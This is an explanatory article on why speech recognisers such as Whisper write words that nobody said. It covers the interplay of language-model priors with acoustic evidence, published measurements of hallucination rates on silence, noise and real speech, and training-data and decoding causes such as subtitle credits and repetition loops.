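# When speech recognisers write what they expect instead of what they hear

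## How does a speech recogniser combine sound with expectation?

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text for uses such as captions, dictation, meeting minutes and drafts of medical notes. A recogniser uses both the recorded sound and learned expectations about which words tend to follow one another. These expectations improve accuracy because many stretches of speech fit several words about equally well. But where a recording contains only silence, music, a cough or a mumble, they can also lead the recogniser to write fluent words that nobody said, which look like any others in the transcript.

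### The classical rule

James Baker and teams at IBM and AT&T developed the standard statistical framework in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013). Call the recorded sound A and a candidate sequence of words W. The recogniser should choose the sequence with the highest probability given the sound, written P(W | A). Bayes' rule breaks that quantity into parts that are easier to estimate:

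P(W | A) = P(W) × P(A | W) / P(A)

The denominator P(A) is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change which one comes out on top. What remains is the rule:

choose the W that maximises P(W) × P(A | W)

P(W) is the prior, the probability of the words W before considering the recording. It comes from a language model, which for a long time was a table of how often short runs of words occur in a large collection of text. P(A | W) is the probability of the recording A if somebody said W. It comes from a separate acoustic model and represents the acoustic evidence, which is whatever the recording contributes for or against a word. W can also be an empty sequence, which should have the highest probability when the recording is of a silent room.

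*Towards an Improved Performance Measure for Language Models* (Ueberla, 1997) has a toy example that shows how much a language model's probabilities can affect the transcript. The vocabulary is "are", "bar", "cookie" and "dinner". Somebody says "bar", and the sound fits "bar" and "are" about equally well. Suppose it hardly fits the other two. If the language model gives the four words probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then "are" comes out at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, and the recogniser transcribes the wrong word. If the probabilities are reversed, from 0.1 for "are" up to 0.4 for "dinner", then "bar" comes out at 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 67%, and the same recording is transcribed correctly. The first language model gives "bar" a higher probability than the second does, but still causes the error because it gives the similar-sounding "are" an even higher one.

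If the sound had fitted "bar" a hundred times better than "are", the recogniser would have chosen the right word with either language model. The prior matters most when the candidates fit the sound about equally well.

### One network in place of two models

In a classical system an engineer can inspect the two factors separately, since each comes from its own model. Most research since then has moved to end-to-end recognisers: single neural networks that learn from recordings paired with transcripts and compute P(W | A) directly. Many of them write the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the probability of the whole transcript as a product:

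P(w₁, …, wₙ | A) = P(w₁ | A) × P(w₂ | w₁, A) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, A)

Each factor depends on the audio and on the text so far. Without the audio, A, each factor would be the probability of the next token given only the earlier ones, which is what an ordinary language model computes. The formula therefore still includes expectations about the text. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Language Model Estimation Based Adaptive Language Model Fusion for Domain Adaptation*, describe these expectations as a language model that the network learns implicitly from its training transcripts, usually called the internal language model. It has no separate output. When the network gives a token a probability of 0.80, that number combines expectation with acoustic evidence and doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers can estimate the internal language model from outside, but an ordinary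 transcript includes at most the combined number, reported for a word or passage as the confidence score.

Merging the two models has recognised drawbacks. In *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) point out that the merged model's implicit prior can learn only from the transcripts of the training audio, whereas a separate language model can learn from any text. They also list the loss of modularity, which might have helped to explain a system's output. They leave open whether keeping the two models separate made recognition less accurate.

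### Whisper, transducers and speech LLMs

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is an end-to-end recogniser with an encoder and a decoder. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Whisper splits audio into 30-second windows and computes a spectrogram for each. The spectrogram records how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, measured every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 measurements per window. Two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring measurements, reduce these to 1,500, and the encoder turns them into 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds of sound.

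The decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time. At each step, it uses the tokens written so far to calculate a weight for each of the encoder's vectors, an operation called cross-attention. It then uses the weighted vectors and the earlier tokens to produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It repeats these steps until it produces an end marker. For a window without speech, the correct output is a special no-speech token.

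Radford and colleagues call this decoder an "audio-conditional language model". In some training examples they included the transcript of the preceding audio, hoping the decoder would learn to use the wider text to resolve unclear sound. They trained the model on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts already online, about 117,000 hours of it in 96 languages other than English. They filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made and dropped some poor sources after inspecting them manually. At that scale they could not check every transcript against its audio, which is relevant to why the model inserts words.

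Other recognisers combine sound and expectation differently. A transducer moves through the encoded audio frame by frame. At each frame it produces zero or more tokens, then a blank symbol that moves it to the next frame. Each token is therefore tied to a particular moment in the recording, whereas Whisper's decoder can draw on any part of the 30 seconds for any token. A small prediction network summarises the tokens written so far, and a joint network combines that summary with the current frame. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that the prediction network acts as a language model, so expectation comes from an identifiable component. Of the three approaches, connectionist temporal classification (CTC) relies least on expectation, because it labels each frame without regard to the labels on the others. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it does not implicitly learn a language model, and developers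 normally have to add one.

Speech LLMs replace the purpose-built decoder with a large language model already trained on large collections of text. An encoder processes the sound, and a projector converts the result into the kind of vectors the language model uses for text. *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026) gives Canary-Qwen and Phi-4-Multimodal as examples. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) attributes the appeal of this design to the LLM's language modelling capacity and world knowledge. In the classical rule's terms, the LLM supplies a prior learned from far more text than any collection of transcripts could provide. A better encoder could offset this stronger prior, so only tests can show whether speech LLMs invent more words.

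Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but many others are still based on it. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had compared 86 recognisers by 27 March 2026. Of the open models, 32% derive from Whisper's encoder or architecture. Six of the ten most accurate systems on short English recordings were speech LLMs.

### Misheard words and invented words

Accuracy here means a low word error rate (WER). To compute it, one aligns the output with a reference transcript, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference. Jurafsky and Martin work through a telephone call in which the speaker said "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night". The recogniser got the last two words right, but for everything before them it wrote "i got it to the fullest i love to portable form of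 stores". That makes six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against 13 reference words, a WER of 76.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. The rate is undefined for a silent recording, because the reference has no words to divide by.

On the leaderboard of Srivastav and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 has an average word error rate of 7.44%, and the best system has 5.42%. Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so a wrong "the" counts as much as a wrong dose. It also combines errors with quite different causes.

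Writing "form of stores" for "phone upstairs" is a misrecognition, because the words are wrong but sound similar to what was said. A hallucination is transcribed text that sounds like nothing in the audio. Early versions of Whisper regularly hallucinated names for the people speaking, because many of the training transcripts labelled the speakers. The names were plausible but almost always wrong, and nobody had said them. Radford and colleagues fixed this by training the models a little further on transcripts without these labels.

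The definition's wording follows Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, who paid annotators to mark hallucinations in the output of seven recognisers on recorded earnings calls. The annotators compared the text with the recording and ignored the reference transcript. They had a separate label for looping, where the recogniser repeats a word or phrase that the speaker did not. Two people judged each file independently, and a third settled disputes. Initial agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so listeners can apply the distinction in practice, though a mumbled word will sometimes be borderline.

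The two kinds of error also seem to behave differently. As Radford and colleagues enlarged Whisper, it confused similar-sounding words less and less, but repetition loops and text unrelated to the audio were more persistent. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in passages with a WER as low as 6.25%, so a low WER doesn't rule them out.

### Two doses with the same confidence

The confidence score cannot show which words came from the sound. Suppose a doctor dictates a prescription and coughs over the number, so loudly that the recording would be the same whatever the dose was. Then P(A | W) is equal for every candidate dose and drops out of the comparison, leaving only the prior. Given the drug and the preceding words, the dose is 75 milligrams in 80% of cases, so the model writes "75" with a confidence of 0.80.

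In another recording a doctor says "40", an unusual dose with a prior of 0.02. This time the number is audible. The sound is 200 times as probable if the doctor said "40" as it is if the doctor said some other dose. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in the form of odds:

prior odds × support from the sound = posterior odds

(0.02 / 0.98) × 200 ≈ 4.08

Odds of 4.08 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.08 / 5.08, which is again about 0.80.

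Both scores can be well calibrated, even though only the 40 came from the recording. Confidence scores are calibrated when they match the share of words that are correct, so about 80% of words with a score of 0.80 should be right. Among a hundred doses hidden by coughs in this way, about 80 will have been 75. Among a hundred unusual doses with this much support from the sound, about 80 will also be right.

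One can tell such cases apart by asking what the confidence score would be without the sound of the word. The part of the score that would remain is prior-driven confidence, and the rest is evidence-driven confidence.

| Dose written | Prior | Support from the sound | Confidence score | Prior-driven confidence | Evidence-driven confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, under a cough | 0.80 | 1 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
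| 40, audible | 0.02 | 200 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

A reader who doubts the 40 can replay the recording and has a fair chance of confirming or correcting it. Replaying the cough won't reveal the dose, so the reader would have to ask the doctor or find the prescription. The two kinds of error also affect different patients. In that context the model writes "75" for every such cough, which is right for every patient on the usual dose and wrong for everyone else. An average accuracy of 80% hides the fact that patients on unusual doses get no correct entries.

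The prior limits how high evidence-driven confidence can go. Suppose the doctor had said "75" audibly, with the same 200-to-1 support from the sound. The prior odds of 4 to 1 would become 800 to 1, and the confidence score would rise to 0.999. The evidence-driven part would be only 0.20, compared with 0.78 for the 40, although the sound was equally clear. A small value can therefore mean either that the sound was missing or that the word was easy to guess. The value can also be negative, when the sound counts against a word but the prior is high enough that the model writes it anyway.

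## How often do recognisers write words that nobody said?

In most tests, Whisper writes words for the majority of clips that contain no speech. The best-known study of recordings of people talking found invented phrases in a little over 1% of short clips, and some newer recognisers do much better on standard benchmarks. These rates depend heavily on which recordings the researchers chose, how they set up the recogniser and what they counted as output.

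### Recordings with no speech

Invented words are easiest to count when the audio contains no speech, because any word in the output must be invented. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 non-speech clips. About 84% came from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds from YouTube, and most of the others came from three smaller sound libraries. The researchers removed every clip whose labels suggested speech, human voices or singing. They also removed all music, because the labels did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. They then added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise, each lasting between 0.1 and 30 seconds.

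Whisper wrote at least one letter or digit for 40.3% of the clips. About 9% of those outputs contained looping. After the researchers collapsed the loops, 41,231 different texts remained, but the 1,270 that appeared more than once made up 67% of the total output. "Thank you" accounted for 24.8% and "thanks for watching" for 10.3%. The ten most common texts, which also include "so", "the", "you" and "okay", made up just over half. Further down the list are "i'm not sure what i'm doing here" (0.54%) and "meow" (0.48%), though "meow" may be accurate if the recording contained a cat. A few outputs were obscene.

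The kind of sound made only a modest difference. In a separate test on 8,272 ten-second AudioSet clips, the rate ranged from 31.4% for background and environmental noise to 48.9% for sounds with an ambiguous source. Animal noises led to the most looping, often on words such as "bark" or "woof".

Clip length seems to matter more. The researchers cut or joined 200 clips to fixed lengths. Whisper wrote words for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths, so the sound alone does not determine the phrase. These 200 clips were not typical, however. Whisper wrote words for 70.5% of them at their original lengths, and for around 40% of ordinary ten-second AudioSet clips, compared with 11.6% of the ten-second versions in this experiment. The experiment is good evidence that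 length has an effect, but the percentages may not apply to other recordings.

Non-speech audio next to speech also causes hallucinations. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the transcripts when the additions lasted one second, 11.9% at 10 seconds, 27.8% at 20 seconds and 44.5% at 30 seconds. They counted only loops and phrases from a prepared list, so they will have missed other inventions. Pure silence caused hallucinations almost as often as noise (17.1% compared with 21.1%), but silence mostly produced stock phrases, while noise mostly produced loops.

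*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, September 2026) reports much higher rates. The tests used 42 clips of room tone (the faint background noise of an empty room), 600 pieces of music and 1,168 other sounds labelled as containing no voice. Large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of the room-tone clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of the other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate was 100% for all three.

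Two other versions that OpenAI released did about as badly. The older large-v2 wrote words for 85.7% of the room-tone clips and almost 99% of everything else. Large-v3-turbo, a much smaller model with four decoder layers instead of large-v3's 32, wrote words for 59.5% of the room-tone clips, 96.7% of the music and 80.7% of the labelled sounds. On room tone, turbo and large-v3 differed by only one of the 42 clips, or 2.4 percentage points. Zolkepli acknowledges that some of the music may contain singing, so the figure for labelled sounds is the most dependable of the three.

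Turbo is especially prone to looping. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase repeats a known number of times, then divided the number of repeats in each transcript by the true number. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was 1 for large-v3 and 18 for turbo. On ordinary read sentences in 58 languages, turbo looped in 4.7% of clips and large-v3 in 0.9%.

These models are still widely used. According to Zolkepli, people download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, compared with 568,000 times for its nearest open rival.

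### Subtitle credits

Many of the stock phrases clearly come from online video. In *The Sound of Silence*, Healy quotes a user's complaint that Whisper always transcribes complete silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". Other users replied that silence in German had produced "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", a subtitling credit for a public broadcaster, and that silence in Romanian had produced a reminder to like and subscribe. Zolkepli adds a Russian phrase meaning "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". In English, Barański and colleagues found "subtitles by the amara org community" in 0.46% of the invented outputs.

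A credit like this is easy to spot in a meeting transcript, but an invented "thank you" is hard to spot because people say it so often. It is also more than twice as common as any other invention on the English list.

Different versions of Whisper tend to fail on the same recordings. Zolkepli assembled 4,421 real recordings in which a voice activity detector, software that marks where somebody is speaking, found no speech. Large-v2, large-v3 and turbo wrote something on every one. The result is more informative for large-v2 and turbo than for large-v3, where it is largely due to selection, since many of the recordings were included because large-v3 had already written words on them. On these recordings, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of turbo's exactly matched an entry in a list of 40,891 known invented phrases in 100 languages.

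### Why the rates for one model differ

Three teams have now tested large-v3 on non-speech audio and found that it wrote words 40% to 97% of the time. The third study, *AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds such as sirens, drilling, air conditioners and street music.

| Study | Audio | Clips with words | Clips with any output |
|---|---|---|---|
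| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips of sounds, noise and silence | 40.3% | not given |
| Shankar and colleagues | city sounds | 89.2% | 98.0% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 600 pieces of music | 97.0% | 100% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 other sounds | 89.9% | 100% |

The rates vary partly because some of them count punctuation. On the same clips and with the same settings, Shankar and colleagues get 89.2% if they count only words and 98.0% if they also count punctuation. For room tone, the two rates differ by 38 percentage points. A full stop on its own does little harm to a reader, so the rate for words is more useful.

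The rate also depends on the settings. Barański and colleagues told Whisper that the language was English and otherwise mostly kept the defaults of OpenAI's own software. That software has safeguards, including a threshold on the probability of the no-speech token that can suppress the text for a window. Zolkepli did not specify the language and switched off the safeguard that retries doubtful passages with more randomness. Other programs lack these safeguards, and Zolkepli gives the example of vLLM, which companies use to run models on servers.

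Beam search, a setting meant to improve accuracy, can make Whisper hallucinate more often. By default, Whisper's decoder keeps only the most probable token at each step. With beam search, it carries several candidate transcripts forward and chooses among them at the end. In the tests that joined sounds to correctly transcribed speech, Barański and colleagues detected hallucinations in 19.5% of transcripts with one candidate and 28.0% with three.

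The choice of clips probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap. UrbanSound8K clips average under four seconds, while AudioSet clips usually last ten, and recognisers seem to write more stock phrases when clips are very short. But none of the three teams tried the others' settings on its own recordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the audio and how much from the software.

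The rate can vary far more than this between corpora. Zolkepli ran large-v3 over several public collections and kept any clip with either of two warning signs: a run of six or more repeated tokens, or words where the voice activity detector found no speech. The table gives the number kept per 8,000 clips.

| Collection | Contents | Clips kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube sound, not cut to speech | 4,376 | 54.70% |
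| AMI | meetings, distant microphones | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | conference calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| VoxPopuli | parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, clean part | curated read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

GigaSpeech and AudioSet both draw on YouTube, but Whisper invents text more than 130 times as often on AudioSet. GigaSpeech's clips include only the stretches where somebody is talking, which leaves out most of the places where Whisper invents text. A developer who tests only on speech corpora will therefore conclude that the problem is tiny. A phone left recording on a table produces audio more like AudioSet, with long gaps between the talking.

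Shankar and colleagues show the same effect within a single corpus, TED-LIUM, which consists of recorded TED talks. The usual scoring procedure discards segments that have no transcript, which make up 314 of the 1,469 test segments (21%). When they included those segments, large-v3's word error rate rose from 3.8% to 12.4%. The extra errors must come almost entirely from text that the model wrote for the segments without transcripts, although a few of these may contain words that the transcribers left out.

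### Interviews with people who have aphasia

Real speech is harder to study because someone has to decide whether a wrong word has any basis in the recording. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large independent study of Whisper's inventions on speech. It used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive with restricted access, so they are unlikely to be in Whisper's training data. In the recordings, people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. The researchers split nearly 40 hours of English from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, including 5,335 from speakers with aphasia.

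The researchers sent every segment to OpenAI's transcription service twice, in April and May 2023. They then searched for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, because invented text tended to change between runs while text based on the audio stayed much the same. One speaker, for example, said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper got most of this right but added the start of a recipe with softened butter in a mixing bowl. In May, it added an instruction to dip two or three sticks in egg wash.

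The researchers checked the candidates by hand and confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some of these segments had an invention in only one of the two runs, so the share of all transcripts is slightly lower, at 312 of 26,280, or 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times. The researchers also did not count passages in other languages, although at least one ended with the Chinese for "thanks for watching".

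The researchers classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% imitated a broadcaster or sent the reader to a website. Whisper added several killings and a "terror knife" to one speaker's hesitant story about a boy and an umbrella. But the 38% also includes a Cinderella story that ends with "Thank you for watching!". The researchers classified only the text and did not trace its effects on anyone, so the figure doesn't measure how often the inventions hurt people.

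Invented words appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of segments from controls. The gap remained when the researchers matched the two groups on age, education and other characteristics (1.8% and 1.1%). They suspected that pauses caused the gap. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for a control.

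Their regression supports this only in part. It estimates how the odds of an invention change with each characteristic while the others stay fixed, and its coefficient for the voiceless share of a segment is 0.951. A difference of 26 percentage points, the gap between the groups, therefore multiplies the odds by

e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28

After allowing for pauses, aphasia still multiplies the odds that a segment contains an invention by about 1.44 (coefficient 0.368), though the evidence for that estimate is weak (p < 0.1). Other features of the speech of people with aphasia may therefore matter as well as pauses. Segments with more words were also more likely to contain inventions.

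Whisper soon got better at transcribing these recordings. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again, and only 12 still produced inventions. Some reduction was likely by chance, because the text varied from run to run. But 83% of the transcripts of these segments had contained inventions in the spring, so the service had almost certainly changed for the rate to fall to 6%. They also found one new invention in a random sample of 250 segments from the full set.

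They also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was, at that time, specific to OpenAI. The test was biased against Whisper because the researchers had picked segments on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser may fail on different ones. A fair comparison would require searching each service's output on all 13,140 segments with equal care.

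### Seven recognisers on difficult calls

The HALAS dataset, which Barański and colleagues published in June 2026, shows that other companies' recognisers invent words too. Its earnings calls come from Earnings-22, a 119-hour corpus with speakers from 27 countries. The researchers ran seven recognisers on all 57,390 segments and measured how much the transcripts of each segment disagreed. They then gave annotators the segments with the most disagreement, which they assumed were the hardest to transcribe. They dropped segments that had no speech, had people talking over one another or were mainly in languages other than English, which left 3,611.

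| Recogniser | Clips with hallucinations | Share of hallucinations from its ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 53% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 29.4% | 66% |
| CrisperWhisper (a modified large-v2) | 21.4% | 48% |
| Nvidia Canary | 33.6% | 44% |
| Nvidia Canary Flash | 30.4% | 34% |
| Nvidia Parakeet | 33.7% | 83% |

Parakeet hallucinated on more of these clips than Whisper large-v3 did, even though it is a transducer, which ties each token to a moment in the recording. But its hallucinations were unusually repetitive and mostly minor.

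On average, ten phrases made up 55% of each model's hallucinations. The most common included "you", "thank you", "okay" and "good". "Question" and "ahead" also appeared on every model's list, and both fit calls where a moderator invites the next caller to go ahead with a question. "Thanks for watching" was not among the most common phrases. The invented words in these calls fit their context much better than those Whisper writes over silence.

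The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, to label each hallucination as minor, moderate or severe. A severe hallucination is one that contradicts or alters the meaning. More than a quarter were severe even for the three models with the mildest hallucinations (Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and large-v3), and more than 38% were severe for both Canary models and large-v2. GPT-4o mini gave consistent answers when asked five times, but that does not show that a human reader would agree with them.

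Barański and colleagues warn against reading the rates of 21% to 44% as rates in ordinary use. They chose the hardest 6% or so of the segments to find as many hallucinations as possible. But their counts give a rough lower limit for the whole corpus. Annotators marked 858 of large-v3's transcripts as containing a hallucination or a loop. Even if none of the other segments contained one, the rate would be 858 / 57,390, or 1.5%. The lower limit for large-v2 is 2.6%. Zolkepli's automatic search found problems in only 0.39% of clips from the same source, probably because it looked for loops and words over silence. It would miss a "thank you" added to the end of a real sentence.

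Some newer recognisers do far better on standard test sets. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) compares six existing speech LLMs with a new one. On English recordings, each hallucinated on at most 0.014% of samples, or about one in 7,000. Rates for Mandarin ranged from 0.003% to 0.053%. Rates were higher for speech that switches between languages, with Qwen3-Omni's the highest at 1.8%. These test sets are mostly speech, so they barely test what the same models do during a long pause.

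The choice of test sets also affects these rates. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports a rate of 0.002% on Mandarin for another new recogniser. Its evaluation leaves out three benchmarks on which no model hallucinated, which raises every model's rate, and one with many short, unreliably labelled samples, which lowers every model's rate.

### What word error rate misses

An invented sentence barely changes the word error rate (WER) of a long transcript. Suppose a consultation contains 2,000 words. One recogniser makes 100 small mistakes, such as "a" for "the", and has a WER of 100 / 2,000, or 5%. Another makes 88 small mistakes and adds a twelve-word sentence about an allergy that nobody mentioned. Its WER is (88 + 12) / 2,000, which is also 5%. The invented sentence adds 0.6 points to that rate, less than a third of the gap between Whisper large-v3 and the top system on the Open ASR Leaderboard.

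In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) had already found that models with similar word error rates can differ in how readily they hallucinate, but the researchers had to disturb the input to reveal the difference.

*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHALLOW, a benchmark that tries to separate the kinds of error that WER adds together. It gives each transcript four scores, one each for word errors (added, replaced or missing words), difference in sound, damage to grammar and change of meaning. In one example from medical speech, the speech LLM Phi-4-Multimodal transcribed "i can not rotate my neck" without the "not". That is one error in six words, a WER of about 17%, but it reverses the meaning. When the same model wrote "light headed" for "lightheaded" in a three-word sentence,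 the WER was 67% and the meaning did not change.

Across twelve models and ten datasets, Phi-4-Multimodal had the lowest average WER, at 12.1%. Parakeet's was 12.5%, but its transcripts were closer to the reference in sound and meaning. The four scores were closely correlated (above 0.80) when WER was between 10% and 30%. The correlation broke down on very poor transcripts, and by a WER of 90% the scores for wrong words and changed meaning moved in opposite directions. WER is therefore least informative about the type of error on difficult recordings, where invented words are most likely.

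SHALLOW does not measure how often a recogniser invents words in the strict sense. It compares the transcript with a reference text and never uses the recording. It also counts "I bent to the retirement party" as a phonetic fabrication, although writing "bent" for "went" is an ordinary misrecognition. A missing "not" is an omission rather than an invented word.

### Unfamiliar recordings

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, come closer to a rate for different kinds of speech. They ran a range of recognisers on up to 1,000 clips from each of more than a dozen sources and asked GPT-4o mini to compare every transcript with the reference. Their hallucination rate is the share of clips where it found a hallucination. The results for Whisper large-v3 include:

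| Recordings | Word error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Primock57 (medical consultations) | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| AMI (meetings) | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Supreme Court speech | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| BERSt (speech in homes) | 32.4% | 15.8% |

The medical consultations and the court recordings have almost the same word error rate, but the court recordings have more than three times the hallucination rate.

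Atwany and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each source was by comparing the models' internal representations of its audio with those for LibriSpeech. Hallucination rates were higher for sources that differed more from LibriSpeech, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation is based on about a dozen sources that differ in many ways, including noise, accent and subject matter, so it does not isolate unfamiliarity as the cause. Still, developers cannot assume that a rate measured on audiobooks will hold in a clinic or a courtroom.

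Larger models generally hallucinated less, although the gains shrank as the models grew. The smallest Whisper model had a hallucination rate of 1.7% on LibriSpeech and 50.6% on a collection of accented English, where large-v3 had a rate of 2.5%. Encoder-only models, which have no separate decoder to write the text, hallucinated least in proportion to their other errors but made more errors overall. HuBERT, one of these models, hallucinated less than large-v3 on interviews with celebrities (2.4% against 7.9%) but much more on meetings (29.5% against 10.1%).

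All these rates depend on a judge that compares two texts and cannot check the recording. In a test on 500 transcripts, mostly very inaccurate ones, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two human annotators agreed 71% of the time. It did worse on HALAS, where people who had listened to the recordings found hallucinations in only 30% of the large-v3 transcripts it flagged. The rates from Atwany and colleagues may therefore be too high, perhaps by a wide margin on hard audio, where a badly misheard sentence can look like an invented one.

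## Why does expectation take over when the sound is missing?

Under the classical rule, the empty transcript is one of the candidates, and a recording of a silent room should strongly favour it. When Whisper writes words anyway, either its training has made the empty transcript improbable or its decoder makes little use of the evidence that nobody is speaking. Both seem to happen. Training data is the best-supported explanation, while the least supported is that newer recognisers inherit the behaviour from Whisper.

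### Credits over closing music

Whisper learned from online video, where subtitles often include text that nobody speaks. According to a user Healy quotes, subtitlers often put a copyright notice at the end of their file, where the video has only music, applause or silence, so the model learned to associate those sounds with a notice. The subtitle credits Whisper writes support this explanation, because it is hard to see where else a German broadcaster's credit could have come from. GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a similar case, in which Whisper kept adding YouTube-style appeals to viewers to the transcript of a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast.

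Radford and colleagues paired each 30-second window of audio with the part of the transcript that fell inside it, and they trained Whisper to produce the no-speech token when a window had no speech. But they used only a sample of the speechless windows, which may have made credits overrepresented in the training data. Suppose that 100 windows of closing music include 90 with no text and 10 with the same credit. If the researchers identify speechless windows by their empty transcripts and keep one in ten, 9 empty windows remain alongside all 10 credits. The share of windows correctly labelled as having no speech falls from 90% to 47%, and a model that always picks the most probable transcript will now write the credit. These numbers are invented, but any sampling that removes only windows with empty transcripts increases the credit's share.

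Frieske and Shi tested the effect of false text directly by training the same network several times on about 104,000 audiobook recordings, adding 10,000 or 20,000 recordings with the wrong transcripts. When each added recording had its own wrong sentence, the word error rate on clean test speech rose from 7.3% to 8.5%. When many different recordings shared the same wrong sentences, it rose to 16.8%, and the model often copied those sentences into its transcripts of new recordings. Stock credits are repeated in the same way at the end of thousands of different videos. The experiment used speech rather than music or silence, but it is good evidence that repeated false text can cause invented output.

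A shortage of training examples with empty transcripts could make the problem worse. *Swedish Whispers* (2025) gives this as one hypothesis and added 100 hours of non-speech audio to its training data as a precaution. Zolkepli's results suggest that the shortage is not the whole explanation. Zolkepli trained large-v3 further in 33 separate runs, using a mixture in which 77% of the clips had an empty transcript. Of the resulting models, 28 still wrote words on more than 90% of the real recordings without speech. Each run lasted only 1,000 steps, however, so longer training might have done more.

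OpenAI's explanation appears in *Whisper*, the Hugging Face model card for large-v3, which repeats parts of OpenAI's original card. It attributes hallucinations to noisy training data and hypothesises that the models, because of their general knowledge of language, mix transcription with "trying to predict the next word". The part that predicts the next word corresponds to the internal language model. This would explain why the invented text is fluent and often suits its context, but not why the model predicts another word instead of the end of the transcript. The card reports no experiment that tests the hypothesis.

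### How a loop builds up

The decoder calculates each token's probability from the audio and from the tokens it has already written, including any wrong ones. Suppose somebody says "okay" once and leaves the room, so that the rest of the window contains only the hum of a fan. After writing "okay", the decoder has to give a probability to every possible next token, including the end marker. With invented numbers, the next few steps might look like this:

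| Text so far | Probability of another "okay" | Probability of the end marker |
|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| okay okay | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| okay okay okay | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| okay okay okay okay | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The first false "okay" is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. It then makes a third "okay" more probable, because a word that appears twice in a row in a transcript often appears again. Each copy strengthens the pattern, and the fan noise contains no competing word. A decoder that always takes the most probable token will keep writing "okay" until it reaches the software's length limit. A decoder that chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities can leave the loop, but if the probability of another "okay" stays at 0.90, it will still write nine more on average.

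In practice, loops often start from repetition in the audio. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) reports that saying "hey" ten times can make Whisper write it hundreds of times. It also reports loops when speakers switched languages and when the audio was fragmented or very noisy.

Experiments with Whisper suggest that feedback from the text is only part of the cause. They altered one component of the decoder at a time on 102 English and Japanese recordings on which Whisper tended to loop. Altering self-attention, which lets the decoder use its own earlier text, made no measurable difference, though it should have mattered most if feedback were the only cause. Cross-attention, which draws on the audio, mattered far more. Replacing its output in layer 23 with values from a clean recording stopped 76% of the loops, and doing the same in layer 18 stopped another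 13%. Perhaps the decoder keeps returning to the same moment in the audio, and the repeated text then makes it harder to move on.

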